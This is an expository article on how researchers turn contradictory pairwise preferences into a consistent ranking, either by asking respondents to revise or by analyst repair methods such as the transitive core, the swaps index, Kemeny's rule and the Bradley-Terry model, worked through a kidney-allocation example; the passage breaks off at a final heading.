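# Resolving inconsistent preferences: asking respondents to revise or letting analysts impute an ordering

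## Contradictory preferences and the two ways to resolve them

Researchers often learn what people prefer by asking them to compare two options at a time. The answers sometimes contradict one another, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists, psychologists, survey researchers and developers of AI systems all encounter such answers, and most of them need a single order from best to worst. They can show the person the contradiction and let them resolve it, or they can apply a rule or an algorithm that produces an order without going back to the person. Which works better depends largely on why the answers conflict, and researchers can rarely tell that from the answers alone.

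The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of one thing with another. It belongs to someone, unlike a claim that one thing is better than another in general. In textbook theory, a person comparing two options prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked without treating them as equal. For example, someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds ten dollars to the salary, while someone who cannot rank the jobs will usually still be unable to rank them after the raise.

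Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It is an axiom, a rule of consistent choice that a theory of rational choice assumes. Every cycle, a set of preferences that leads back to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, violates transitivity.

### Three kidney patients

Suppose a respondent has to say which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and follows a simple rule. If the patients' ages differ by more than ten years, the kidney goes to the younger one. Otherwise it goes to the one who has waited longer. There are three patients:

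| Patient | Age | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 6 |
| B | 38 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 2 |

A and B are eight years apart in age, so the respondent goes by waiting time and chooses A, who has waited six years to B's four. B and C are also eight years apart, so the respondent chooses B, who has waited four years to C's two. But A and C are sixteen years apart, so the respondent goes by age and chooses C. The respondent has applied the same rule correctly all three times, yet prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

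The cycle arises because the threshold applies to the *difference* between two patients. Each eight-year gap falls below the threshold, but the two gaps together do not. A threshold on each patient's own value, such as sorting patients by whether they have dependents and then adding up points, cannot cause a cycle because it gives every patient a score by which they can be ranked.

The rule is made up, but people do reason this way. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States about how they would allocate kidneys. Almost all brought up age unprompted, and most thought waiting time was important. Several ignored a feature when the two patients differed little on it. One participant considered a two-year gap in waiting time too small to matter and decided on expected years of life instead. Another looked at dependents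 only when the expected years of life were close.

Many models of such choices are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that linear models fail to capture threshold rules. Among the three patients, for example, B is eight years younger than A and has waited two years less, while C differs from A by exactly twice as much on both counts. Any weights that put A ahead of B must therefore put A ahead of C by twice the margin, but the respondent chose C.

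### Why anyone wants a consistent order

If all three patients are on the list for one kidney, the respondent's answers don't determine who should get it, because for each patient the respondent preferred one of the others. A hospital could compare two patients first and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on which pair it started with. Starting with A and B gives the kidney to C, starting with B and C gives it to A, and starting with A and C gives it to B.

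This argument is stronger against cycles than it is for a full ranking. A person who knows that A beats every other option can choose A without ranking the rest. In any finite set, preferences without cycles leave at least one option that no other option beats.

A second argument is that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited. Gustafsson (2022) describes a person with the cycle above who starts out owning A. The person trades A for C, which they prefer, and then trades C for B, which they prefer to C. Finally, they pay a small sum to swap B for A, and so own A again but have less money. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the trades can be repeated until the person's money runs out.

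According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a money pump works only if the options can be combined with money and the person will always pay some amount for each swap, whatever has happened before. A kidney survey does not meet the first condition, because respondents own nothing they could trade. Philosophers and economists disagree about how much the argument proves. Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, side with an earlier paper by Cubitt and Sugden that found money-pump arguments invalid in general.

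Advice and public policy need an ordering for more practical reasons. A policy has to cover pairs that nobody was asked about. In a survey for *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), 289 people each judged all 28 pairs that eight patient profiles can form. But a list of 1,000 patients contains 499,500 pairs, and a ranking or a formula has to fill in nearly all of them. Similarly, a client who asks an adviser which option to take gets no help from hearing that each one loses to another.

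### What a researcher can do with the three answers

| Remedy | What happens to the kidney answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The respondent sees all three answers together and may change any of them, or none | The respondent |
| Reverse one answer | The researcher turns C over A into A over C, for example, which gives the order A, B, C | The researcher, or whoever wrote the algorithm |
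| Drop the respondent | The answers leave the data set | The researcher |
| Leave pairs unranked | The researcher treats the conflicting comparisons as settling nothing | The researcher, unless the survey lets respondents say that they cannot decide |
| Fit a model with response error | A statistical model treats part of the answers as noise and estimates a score for each patient | The researcher chooses the model, and the data then fix the scores |

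Asking again is self-revision, in which the respondent sees a contradiction in their own answers and may change them. Reversing an answer, leaving pairs unranked and fitting a model are forms of analyst repair, in which a researcher or an algorithm turns inconsistent answers into a full or partial consistent ordering without asking the respondent again. Dropping the respondent doesn't resolve the contradiction and can skew the sample, because people who use thresholds may be dropped more often than people who add up points.

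The researcher's choice of which answer to reverse decides who gets the kidney. Reversing C over A puts A first, reversing A over B puts B first, and reversing B over C puts C first. Each repair changes a single answer, so a policy of changing as little as possible does not determine which one to make. Dietrich and colleagues make the general point with their own three-option cycle. A violation shows that at least one preference has to change if the person is to have a consistent order. To know which one, the analyst needs evidence that something went wrong when the person formed that particular preference.

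A model with response error lets analysts handle a cycle without deciding which answer was a mistake. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option one score and makes the chance of preferring one option to another depend on the difference between their scores. In the kidney example, each patient wins once and loses once, so the model gives all three the same score, treats every answer as a coin toss, and loses the respondent's rule. With many more answers per person, the scores usually spread out, but they can still represent a cycle only as noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each respondent's answers and listed the assumption of acyclic preferences among its limitations.

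### Why people give cyclic answers

The simplest cause is response error, random variation that makes an answer differ from the respondent's preference. People misread a number or click too fast. Boerstler and colleagues gave the same people the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and answers to the controversial pairs changed about 10 to 18 percent of the time. Some of that variation may be error, and modest error rates are enough to produce cycles. Suppose a respondent ranks the patients A, B, C and gets each pair wrong with probability *e*, independently. One cycle appears if only the answer on A and C is wrong, with probability *e*(1 − *e*)². The opposite cycle appears if only that answer is right, with probability *e*²(1 − *e*). The sum is *e*(1 − *e*), or 9 percent when *e* is one in ten. The best remedy for such a respondent is to ask the same pairs several times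 or to fit a model that allows for errors.

Alternatively, the respondent may have misapplied a principle. They may have meant to give age and waiting time consistent weights and used the ten-year threshold as a shortcut. On seeing the three answers together, they may notice that the shortcut ignored two eight-year age gaps but counted their sum in full. The respondent has to make the correction, because an analyst who sees only the choices cannot tell which answers were mistaken. Choosing A over B and B over C was wrong if the respondent meant age to matter a great deal, while choosing C over A was wrong if they meant waiting time to dominate.

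The respondent may instead endorse the rule, including the cycle it produces. Someone can sensibly hold that a small difference in age should not decide who gets a kidney, but that a large difference may. If the respondent sees the cycle, keeps it and rejects transitivity as a requirement, the violation is intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, distinguish such violations from those that people would take back once they understood them. Any consistent order then replaces the respondent's policy with one that the respondent rejects. A hospital may still need an order, but it should not present that order as the respondent's view. It could instead ask the respondent how to choose when all three patients are waiting, which the pairwise rule leaves open.

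Finally, a respondent may have no settled preference. Some of the kidney interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their choices, and others said they needed more information about the patients. Earlier kidney surveys mostly looked for strict preferences, while *Indecision Modeling* (2020) tried to examine indecision itself. Whether asking again helps depends on why the preference is unsettled. If reflection would lead the person to one particular answer, a second question is worthwhile. If several answers are equally open, the wording or order of the questions may affect which one the person gives. The person may also be unable to decide however long they think, in which case a forced choice produces an answer that does not reflect a preference. Leaving the pair unranked is then more accurate, but it does not determine which patient gets the kidney.

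All of these causes can produce the same three answers. Researchers need more data, such as repeated choices and response times, to tell the causes apart. Even repeated choices can be ambiguous. Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered most between patients to whom the fitted model gave similar scores, and noted that such people might be indifferent.

### Savage corrects himself

The best-known case of self-revision concerns a different axiom. In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage was in Paris to present his theory of rational choice. Over lunch the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles. In the first, Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11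 percent chance of $500,000. Each choice seems sensible, but together they violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that a choice between two options should not depend on events in which both give the same result.

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) described picturing the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Only tickets 1 to 11 can make a difference, and for those tickets both choices offer the same options, a sure $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the sure sum, so he reversed his second choice and wrote, "I have corrected an error," although he still felt drawn to his original answers.

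He treated cycles the same way. When he noticed one among his own preferences, he felt much as he did when he found that his beliefs contradicted each other, and he had no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences. But he admitted that he could not refute someone who put taste above his axioms. He also held that anyone whose preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle.

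Dietrich and colleagues examined Savage's reasoning and found no misread probability, faulty inference or lapse of self-control in his first answers. The description of the gambles had changed, and Savage trusted the preference he formed when they were described as lottery tickets, a description that matches the structure of his theory. Another person could find the same conflict and give up the preference Savage kept, or could revise as he did and then return to the original preference once the tickets were out of sight. Experimenters who later put such conflicts to other people got mixed results. Savage's example therefore supports giving people the chance to revise, but it does not show an economist how to tell from choices alone which of someone else's preferences is the mistake.

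## Welfare economics: rules that keep only uncontradicted preferences

Savage could decide for himself which of his answers was the mistake, but governments and hospitals usually have to infer what would be better for people from their choices. Welfare economics, the study of how policies affect well-being, standardly treats one option as better for a person than another if the person would choose it over the other. In the kidney example, the respondent gains nothing whoever gets the organ, so "better" can only mean better in the respondent's view.

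The definition breaks down when choices form a cycle. Nishimura (2014), in *The transitive core*, describes a planner who follows it anyway. For the kidney respondent, replacing C with B, B with A, and A with C would each be an improvement. The planner would end up back at C after counting three free gains, whereas a money pump would produce losses over the same kind of cycle.

Some economists keep only the preferences that none of the person's other choices contradict, and leave the other pairs unranked. Others use a theory of how the choices went wrong to infer the underlying preference. In both approaches, the analyst deals with the inconsistency instead of asking the respondent to revise.

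### Unambiguous choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They then call x unambiguously chosen over y. The test covers every set of options that contains both x and y, and every circumstance in which the person faces such a set. These include some that affect choices without making either option better, such as the order of a list or which option is the default. If the kidney respondent picks whichever patient appears on the left of the screen, this rule leaves those two patients unranked.

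Economists usually justify relying on a person's choices by saying that they reveal what the person wants. Bernheim and Rangel instead hold that choices should guide policy simply because the person made them, so their approach needs no account of the preferences behind those choices.

Their first example is a cycle just like the kidney respondent's. If the survey asks only about pairs, the respondent never chooses B when A is available, never chooses C when B is available, and never chooses A when C is available. The relation is then as cyclic as the answers. Now suppose the survey also asks who should get the kidney when all three patients are waiting, and the respondent chooses A. A still ranks above B, and B above C. But with both A and C on offer, the respondent has now chosen each of them once, so that pair becomes unranked. A is the only optimum, meaning an option that no other option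 in the set ranks above. The other two possible answers to the extra question work the same way:

| Choice from all three | A and B | B and C | A and C | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | A above B | B above C | C above A | None |
| A | A above B | B above C | Unranked | A |
| B | Unranked | B above C | C above A | B |
| C | A above B | Unranked | C above A | C |

So the respondent's answer to the extra question settles who gets the kidney, but it doesn't produce a full ranking. In the second row, A is above B and B is above C, but A is not above C, so the relation is not transitive. If only A and C are waiting, both count as optimal, even though the respondent chose C from that pair.

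The relation cannot contain a cycle if the person's choices from every finite set of options count and the person always chooses something. Suppose it did contain a cycle, and the person were offered all the options in it at once. Whatever they chose, the option ranked just above it in the cycle would also be available, but by definition the person never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available. If only choices from pairs count, the first condition fails, because the choice from the whole set is excluded.

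Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their rule ranks every pair of options ranked by any other rule that never overrules a choice. A rule never overrules a choice if it counts anything a person picks from a set as an optimum in that set.

Because the relation never overrules a choice, one mistaken answer can leave a pair unranked. Suppose someone prefers A to B but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If a survey asks the question ten times, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. In nearly all other cases the relation leaves the pair unranked, even if nine answers out of ten agree. Repeating a question helps an analyst who fits a model with response error, but it can only reduce the number of pairs this relation ranks.

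To lose fewer preferences to contradictions, Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. The evidence of misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choices themselves. For example, if someone chooses differently when part of the description is in writing, and the analyst learns that the room was dark, the analyst can exclude that choice. Suppose the kidney respondent misread C's age when comparing A with C. Once that answer is excluded, the choice of A from all three patients puts A above C, and the full order is A, B, C.

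Bernheim and Rangel are sceptical of asking people which of their conflicting choices should count. Such a "meta-choice" is one more choice, made in circumstances of its own, so giving it priority over the original choices takes a further judgment. Asking the person to make that judgment too leads to a regress. Meta-choices may also form cycles. These are objections to justifying deference by choice alone. They leave open other grounds, such as the view Ferreira reviews in *Which choices merit deference* that only choices made after rational deliberation are reliable guides to welfare.

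### The transitive core

Many surveys ask only about pairs of options, and Bernheim and Rangel's relation may then contain cycles. To deal with this case, Nishimura (2018), in the published version of *The transitive core*, assumes that mistakes have distorted a person's complete and transitive preference. He asks how much of that preference an analyst can safely infer from the pairwise answers.

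Write x ≿ y when the answers put x at least as high as y. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y if and only if two conditions hold for every option z:

1. If z ≿ x, then z ≿ y.
2. If y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.

The core ranks x at least as high as y only if everything that matches or beats x also matches or beats y, and x matches or beats everything that y does. *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) equivalently describes the core as the largest set of preferences that an analyst can chain with any of the person's answers without contradicting another answer.

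None of the kidney respondent's answers passes. A over B fails because the respondent also put C above A, and together these imply C over B, but the respondent chose B over C. The other two answers fail in the same way, so the core ranks no pair. Nishimura also recommends this result for a three-option cycle in the earlier version. The cycle is symmetric, so nothing in the answers could justify keeping one preference and dropping another.

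The core can still be useful when a cycle is only part of the data. Suppose there is also a patient D, who is 18 and has waited one year. D is more than ten years younger than each of the others and wins every comparison. The core ranks D above A, B and C, and leaves those three unranked among themselves. If there is one kidney, D gets it, and the cycle among the other three doesn't affect the decision.

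Nishimura argues for the rule by listing six properties that a method of inference should have:

- It ranks x at least as high as y only if the answers do.
- It keeps every preference that is not part of a cycle.
- Renaming the options makes no difference.
- Turning every answer around turns the inferred ranking around.
- If it infers a ranking of two options from a large set of data, it infers the same ranking from any part of the data that includes both.
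- If it infers that x ranks at least as high as y in every group of three that contains them, it infers this from the data as a whole.

He proves that the transitive core is the only method with all six properties, given that the output must be transitive but may be incomplete. The third property largely determines the result in the kidney case. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the cycle unchanged, so a method that kept A over B would also have to keep B over C and C over A, making its output intransitive.

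The theorem requires an answer for every pair. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but was never asked about A and C. These answers are consistent, but the core discards both because chaining them requires an answer on A and C. Nishimura shows that no method has all six properties when answers may be missing. A survey that samples pairs from a long waiting list therefore doesn't meet the theorem's requirement.

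In another of Nishimura's examples, a person ranks ten options consistently from 10 down to 1, except that they choose 1 over 10. This one odd answer puts every preference in some cycle, so a rule that deleted all cyclic preferences would delete everything. The core keeps the order of options 2 to 9 but leaves 1 and 10 unranked against every other option, so 17 of the 45 pairs have no ranking. Most people looking at the data would suspect one slip and still call option 10 the best.

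The core does better when the only problem is that people fail to notice small differences. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to someone who cannot detect a gap smaller than 1.5 points. They call the first and second equal, and the second and third equal, but prefer the first to the third. The core recovers the full order. It puts the first option above the second because the third is noticeably worse than the first but not noticeably worse than the second. Nishimura proves this result more generally for people who treat options as equal when the difference in value is too small to notice. The kidney respondent also ignores small differences in age, but the second criterion, waiting time, creates a cycle of strict preferences that prevents the core from recovering an order.

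Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok extend the idea to choices between gambles by adding the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two a person prefers. Their rational core is the largest part of a person's preferences that satisfies both independence and the chaining requirement. An analyst can find it by taking the transitive core and then keeping only the preferences that hold under every such mixture. Reversing the steps can give a different result. Savage's first answers to Allais conflict with independence, and the rational core excludes that pattern just as the transitive core excludes cycles.

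### Inferring preferences from a theory of the mistake

In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) consider Bernheim and Rangel's relation too coarse and note that it tends to become coarser as data accumulate. They propose starting from a theory of how a person's preference leads to the choices an observer sees. The analyst then looks for the orderings that could have produced all the choices under that theory.

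Their opening example is abstract, but a lunch menu can illustrate it. A café lists curry, pasta and soup in alphabetical order. On Mondays a customer chooses soup whenever it is available, and otherwise curry. On Fridays the customer chooses curry whenever it is available, and otherwise soup. The question is whether the customer prefers curry or soup.

One theory, which economists call satisficing, is that the customer reads down the menu and takes the first dish that is good enough, or the best dish if none is. The standard for "good enough" varies from day to day. On Mondays the customer passes over curry and takes soup, so soup must meet the standard and curry must fall short, which means the customer prefers soup. On Fridays the standard is lower, and the customer takes curry only because it comes first.

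Rubinstein and Salant also describe people who favour whatever a shop or website highlights. Suppose the café highlights soup on Mondays and nothing on Fridays. If the highlighting explains Monday's choices, Friday's choices show the customer's undistorted preference, which is for curry.

Both theories fit every choice, but they rank curry and soup in opposite orders. Learning that the café does highlight soup would not show which theory is right, because this customer may ignore the highlighting. Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks both dishes above pasta but leaves curry and soup unranked, so a café owner can't use it to decide which of the two to drop from the menu.

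Data can rule out some theories. One variant of satisficing assumes that the customer cannot go back and must take the last dish if none is good enough. Under this theory, a customer who chooses soup from the full menu on Mondays finds neither curry nor pasta good enough. If offered only those two, the customer would have to take pasta, the last one, but in fact chooses curry. Rubinstein and Salant suggest discarding every theory that the data contradict in this way and keeping all the orderings that fit any of the rest. Unless the remaining theories imply the same ordering, the analyst again has several candidates.

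A theory can even overturn a preference that a person has never contradicted. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone ranks four options twice, first as c, b, a, d and then as d, b, a, c. Both times b comes ahead of a. If anyone who reverses two options far apart in their true ranking also reverses everything in between, only two true rankings could have produced both reports: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both put a ahead of b. If the true ranking is c, a, b, d, for instance, the first report swaps the neighbours a and b, and the second reverses the whole ranking. Because such a strong conclusion rests on an assumption about errors, an analyst would want evidence for that assumption beyond the two reports.

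In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti also argue for starting from a model, though they acknowledge that this approach has its own problems. Its main advantage is that the assumptions are explicit. An analyst who says "this customer satisfices" has made a claim that others can test, unlike one who simply declares Monday's choice the real one.

### The dispute over preference purification

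Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether there is a true preference to recover. They use "preference purification" to mean treating inconsistent decisions as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this pictures a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that interferes with the agent. Economists who take this approach describe the psychology of the shell in detail, but assume the agent is rational without describing its psychology.

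One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to double its value, so the gap seems irrational, but that does not make either figure correct. Psychology can explain the gap, since people give more weight to losses than to gains, but this explanation does not supply a price that the students would have named without the effect.

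The same problem arises with snacks. Office workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The time of day when someone chooses is no reason to want a different snack next week, but good reasoning also gives no grounds for preferring an apple to a Mars bar.

The kidney respondent is an even harder case for purification. Infante and colleagues report that Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The respondent could have all four and still give the same three answers, because the cycle comes from applying the ten-year rule correctly.

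The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book supplied the phrase, defends purification as a way to measure welfare in applied economics. According to Infante and colleagues, he has serious reservations about nudges, policies that steer people's choices by changing how options are presented. So on his view, economists can work out what people would prefer without concluding that governments should steer them towards it. This answers the worry about paternalism, but Infante and colleagues set that worry aside anyway.

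A defender of purification can point to mistakes that anyone would recognise without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues themselves accept the case of households that buy energy on a needlessly expensive tariff, since they would obviously prefer to pay less for identical energy. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left and fail to notice the traffic coming from the right.

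In both cases, however, the person missed a fact that an observer can establish independently of the choices. With the mugs and the snacks, the observer has only the inconsistency. The objection is persuasive when the inconsistency is the only evidence, as it is for most cycles in survey data unless the researcher has collected something beyond the answers. It also applies to Nishimura's assumption that a complete and transitive preference lies behind the data, although his rule relies little on that assumption when the answers conflict. It applies less to Bernheim and Rangel, who make no claim about what lies behind a choice.

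### How much the cautious rules leave unranked

A rule that avoids unsupported claims may give no guidance. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) measured how serious this problem is by applying both cautious rules to two sets of real choices.

The first came from a laboratory experiment in which 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments. There were two groups of four plans, and the students chose from every possible combination within each group. Fifty-four of them made choices that conflicted. For those 54, Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranked 80 percent of the pairs on average, and the transitive core ranked 76 percent. When Bouacida and Martin used the relations to pick the best plan from a set, an average of 1.32 plans remained under Bernheim and Rangel's relation and 1.38 under the transitive core. Bernheim and Rangel's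 relation ranked half of the pairs or fewer for 9 percent of the 54, and the transitive core did so for 13 percent.

The second set covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. All of them made conflicting choices, yet the two rules ranked 99.2 and 98.5 percent of the pairs of shopping baskets that a person had bought. Bernheim and Rangel's guarantee did not apply because the data did not include a choice from every possible set, and their relation contained cycles for 19 percent of the shoppers, while the transitive core contained none.

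These figures are better than critics of the cautious rules had predicted. But they describe people choosing payments and groceries for themselves, and contested moral questions may produce more conflict. The laboratory result also depended on asking about every combination of plans. Four options form 11 sets of two or more, but the eight patient profiles in the kidney exchange survey form 247, which is more than most respondents would sit through. Only 28 of those sets are pairs. A researcher who has only the pairs can use the transitive core, but it leaves the options in a simple three-way cycle unranked.

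Which pairs the rules leave unranked also matters. Bouacida and Martin describe two consumers who waver between B1 and B2. The first prefers A to both, and the second prefers both to A. The rules leave the same single pair unranked for each consumer. When all three options are available, the rules identify A as best for the first consumer but leave both B1 and B2 as candidates for the second. Similarly, a hospital with one kidney to allocate does not need to resolve any conflicts in how it ranks patients who would not receive it anyway.

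*Empirical welfare economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) finds that even when a person's purchases are consistent, the ranking an economist can infer from them is typically highly incomplete, because nobody faces every choice.

If conflicting choices leave two patients tied at the top, the hospital could draw lots or ask the respondent again. It could also give up the principle of never overruling a choice and use a complete ordering that overrules as little as possible, such as the one that minimises Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index.

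## Algorithms that compute the nearest consistent ordering

An analyst who needs a full ranking, and is willing to overrule some answers to get one, can look for the ordering that contradicts the answers least. Three options have only six possible orderings, so the kidney respondent's case is easy to check by hand. The respondent chose A over B, B over C, and C over A:

| Ordering | Answers it contradicts | Number |
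|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 2 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 |

Three orderings tie at one contradiction each, so counting contradictions eliminates the other three but leaves more than one possible repair. A program that returns a single ordering has broken the tie using something other than the answers, such as the order of the patients in the file. Repeating the survey wouldn't help for this respondent, who applies the ten-year rule correctly every time. After ten rounds, the same three orderings would tie at ten contradictions each.

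### The swaps index

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend this kind of counting to choices from larger sets. Take a candidate ordering and one observed choice. The number of swaps is the number of available options that the ordering ranks above the chosen one. Choosing the second-best option from a set costs one swap, and choosing the worst of five costs four. The analyst weights each choice by how often it occurs in the data and adds up the swaps. The swaps index is the smallest total that any ordering achieves, and the ordering that achieves it is the swaps preference. In symbols, if *f*(*S*, *a*) is the share of the data in which the person chose *a* from the set *S*, the index is the minimum over all orderings of

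Σ *f*(*S*, *a*) × (number of options in *S* ranked above *a*).

If the respondent also picks A when all three patients are waiting, the tie breaks in favor of the ordering A, B, C, which still requires one swap. C, A, B now requires two, because it ranks C above A, the three-way choice, and B, C, A requires three. Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves A and C unranked in this case, but the swaps preference ranks A above C, even though the respondent chose C when only those two were waiting.

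The swaps preference can even reverse a preference that the person never contradicted. Adapting an example of Apesteguia and Ballester's, suppose someone chose A over B 49 times, B over C 49 times, C over A once, and B from all three once. This person never chose A when C was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation puts C above A. The swaps preference is A, B, C, which requires two swaps, while any other ordering requires at least 49. Apesteguia and Ballester see an advantage in using all the data to rank each pair. But the result then depends on how often each question is asked, which the researcher usually decides. If a survey asks the kidney respondent about A and B twice and the respondent gives the same answer both times, reversing that preference requires two swaps instead of one, and B, C, A drops out of the three-way tie even though the respondent has expressed no new view.

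Other measures of distance can give different results. Houtman and Maks proposed dropping as few choices as possible until the rest are consistent. Apesteguia and Ballester compare this measure with the swaps index, using an experiment in which 128 children and students chose bundles of two goods from 11 sets. One participant's choices become consistent after dropping two of them, but reconciling them takes five swaps. Another participant's choices require dropping three, but each of those needs only one swap. The first participant is therefore more consistent by Houtman and Maks's measure but less consistent by the swaps index. When the data contain only pairs, the two measures agree, because every contradicted answer requires exactly one swap. Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2023), in *A rational measure of irrationality*, treat the choice of distance as a separate step. They reject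 an existing measure because it depends only on how many options two patterns of choice disagree on, not on which ones.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index is the only measure, up to a change of scale, that has seven properties they consider desirable. One is neutrality, the same requirement about renaming options that Nishimura imposes. Neutrality makes the tie in the kidney cycle unavoidable, because the renaming that leaves the cycle unchanged turns each of the three best orderings into another. They also prove that almost all possible data sets have a unique swaps preference, but this result allows the frequencies to take any value. A survey with one answer per pair makes all the frequencies equal, and that is where ties occur. A generalised version of the index lets the analyst give some reversals more weight than others. This can break a tie, but the analyst has to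 justify the unequal weights with something other than the answers.

### Ten judgments per pair

Repeated judgments usually give the analyst more to work with. Suppose a different respondent judges each pair ten times. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 8 times, and C beats A 6 times. The majorities still form a cycle, but the orderings no longer tie:

| Ordering | Contradicted on A and B | On B and C | On A and C | Total |
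|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The other three orderings contradict 16, 16 and 20 judgments, so A, B, C is the swaps preference.

For pairwise data, this calculation is the same as a much older way of combining votes. Kemeny proposed in 1959 that a group should adopt the ranking that disagrees with its members' rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains an equivalent formulation using majority margins. Here the margins are 6 for A over B (8 minus 2), 6 for B over C, and 2 for C over A. Every ordering contradicts at least the minority on each pair, for a total of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 judgments. Each majority that an ordering reverses adds its margin to that total. Reversing C over A adds 2, while reversing either of the others adds 6. Kemeny's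 rule therefore resolves a three-option cycle by reversing the majority with the smallest margin.

The swaps index is 10 out of 30, or one third. It is also one third for the bare kidney cycle, where three orderings tie. An analyst who reports only the index and the winning ordering leaves out how close the other orderings came. The winning ordering also ranks A above C, so A would get the kidney if only those two were waiting, although the respondent favoured C in six judgments out of ten.

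### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the search for an ordering with an estimate of scores. It gives each option a positive strength *w* and sets

*P*(A over B) = *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B)).

An option's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, so the logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals A's score minus B's. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Zermelo described the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. AI developers now use it to train reward models on human comparisons.

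To fit the model, the analyst looks for the strengths that make the observed judgments most probable. At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 12 of its 20 comparisons (8 against B and 4 against C), B won 10, and C won 8. The strengths that reproduce these totals are about 1.31, 1 and 0.76, which correspond to scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The ordering is again A, B, C, but the predictions for individual pairs are poor:

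| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% |

No other scores would solve the problem, because Hamilton and colleagues show that the model makes the two directions of a cycle equally likely whatever the scores are. In these data, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A in a single round is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 38 percent, while the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4, or less than 2 percent.

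If the number of judgments per pair stays the same, the fit depends only on how many comparisons each option won, not on which opponents it beat. Another respondent might have consistent majorities, choosing A over B 6 times, B over C 6 times, and A over C 6 times. A again has 12 wins, B has 10 and C has 8, so the model assigns the same scores as before. An analyst who looks only at the scores can't tell the respondent with a strong cycle from the one with a weak but consistent preference. The swaps index doesn't help either, because the consistent respondent's best ordering contradicts 12 judgments and the cyclic respondent's contradicts only 10.

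Counting wins can also select a different winner from Kemeny's rule, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B 6 times out of 10, A beats C 6 times out of 10 and B beats C all 10 times, Kemeny's rule ranks A first because A has a majority over both rivals. But B has 14 wins to A's 12, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. The results differ because the Bradley-Terry model lets B's 10 wins over C make up for its narrow loss to A, whereas Kemeny's rule does not.

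### HodgeRank and the cyclic remainder

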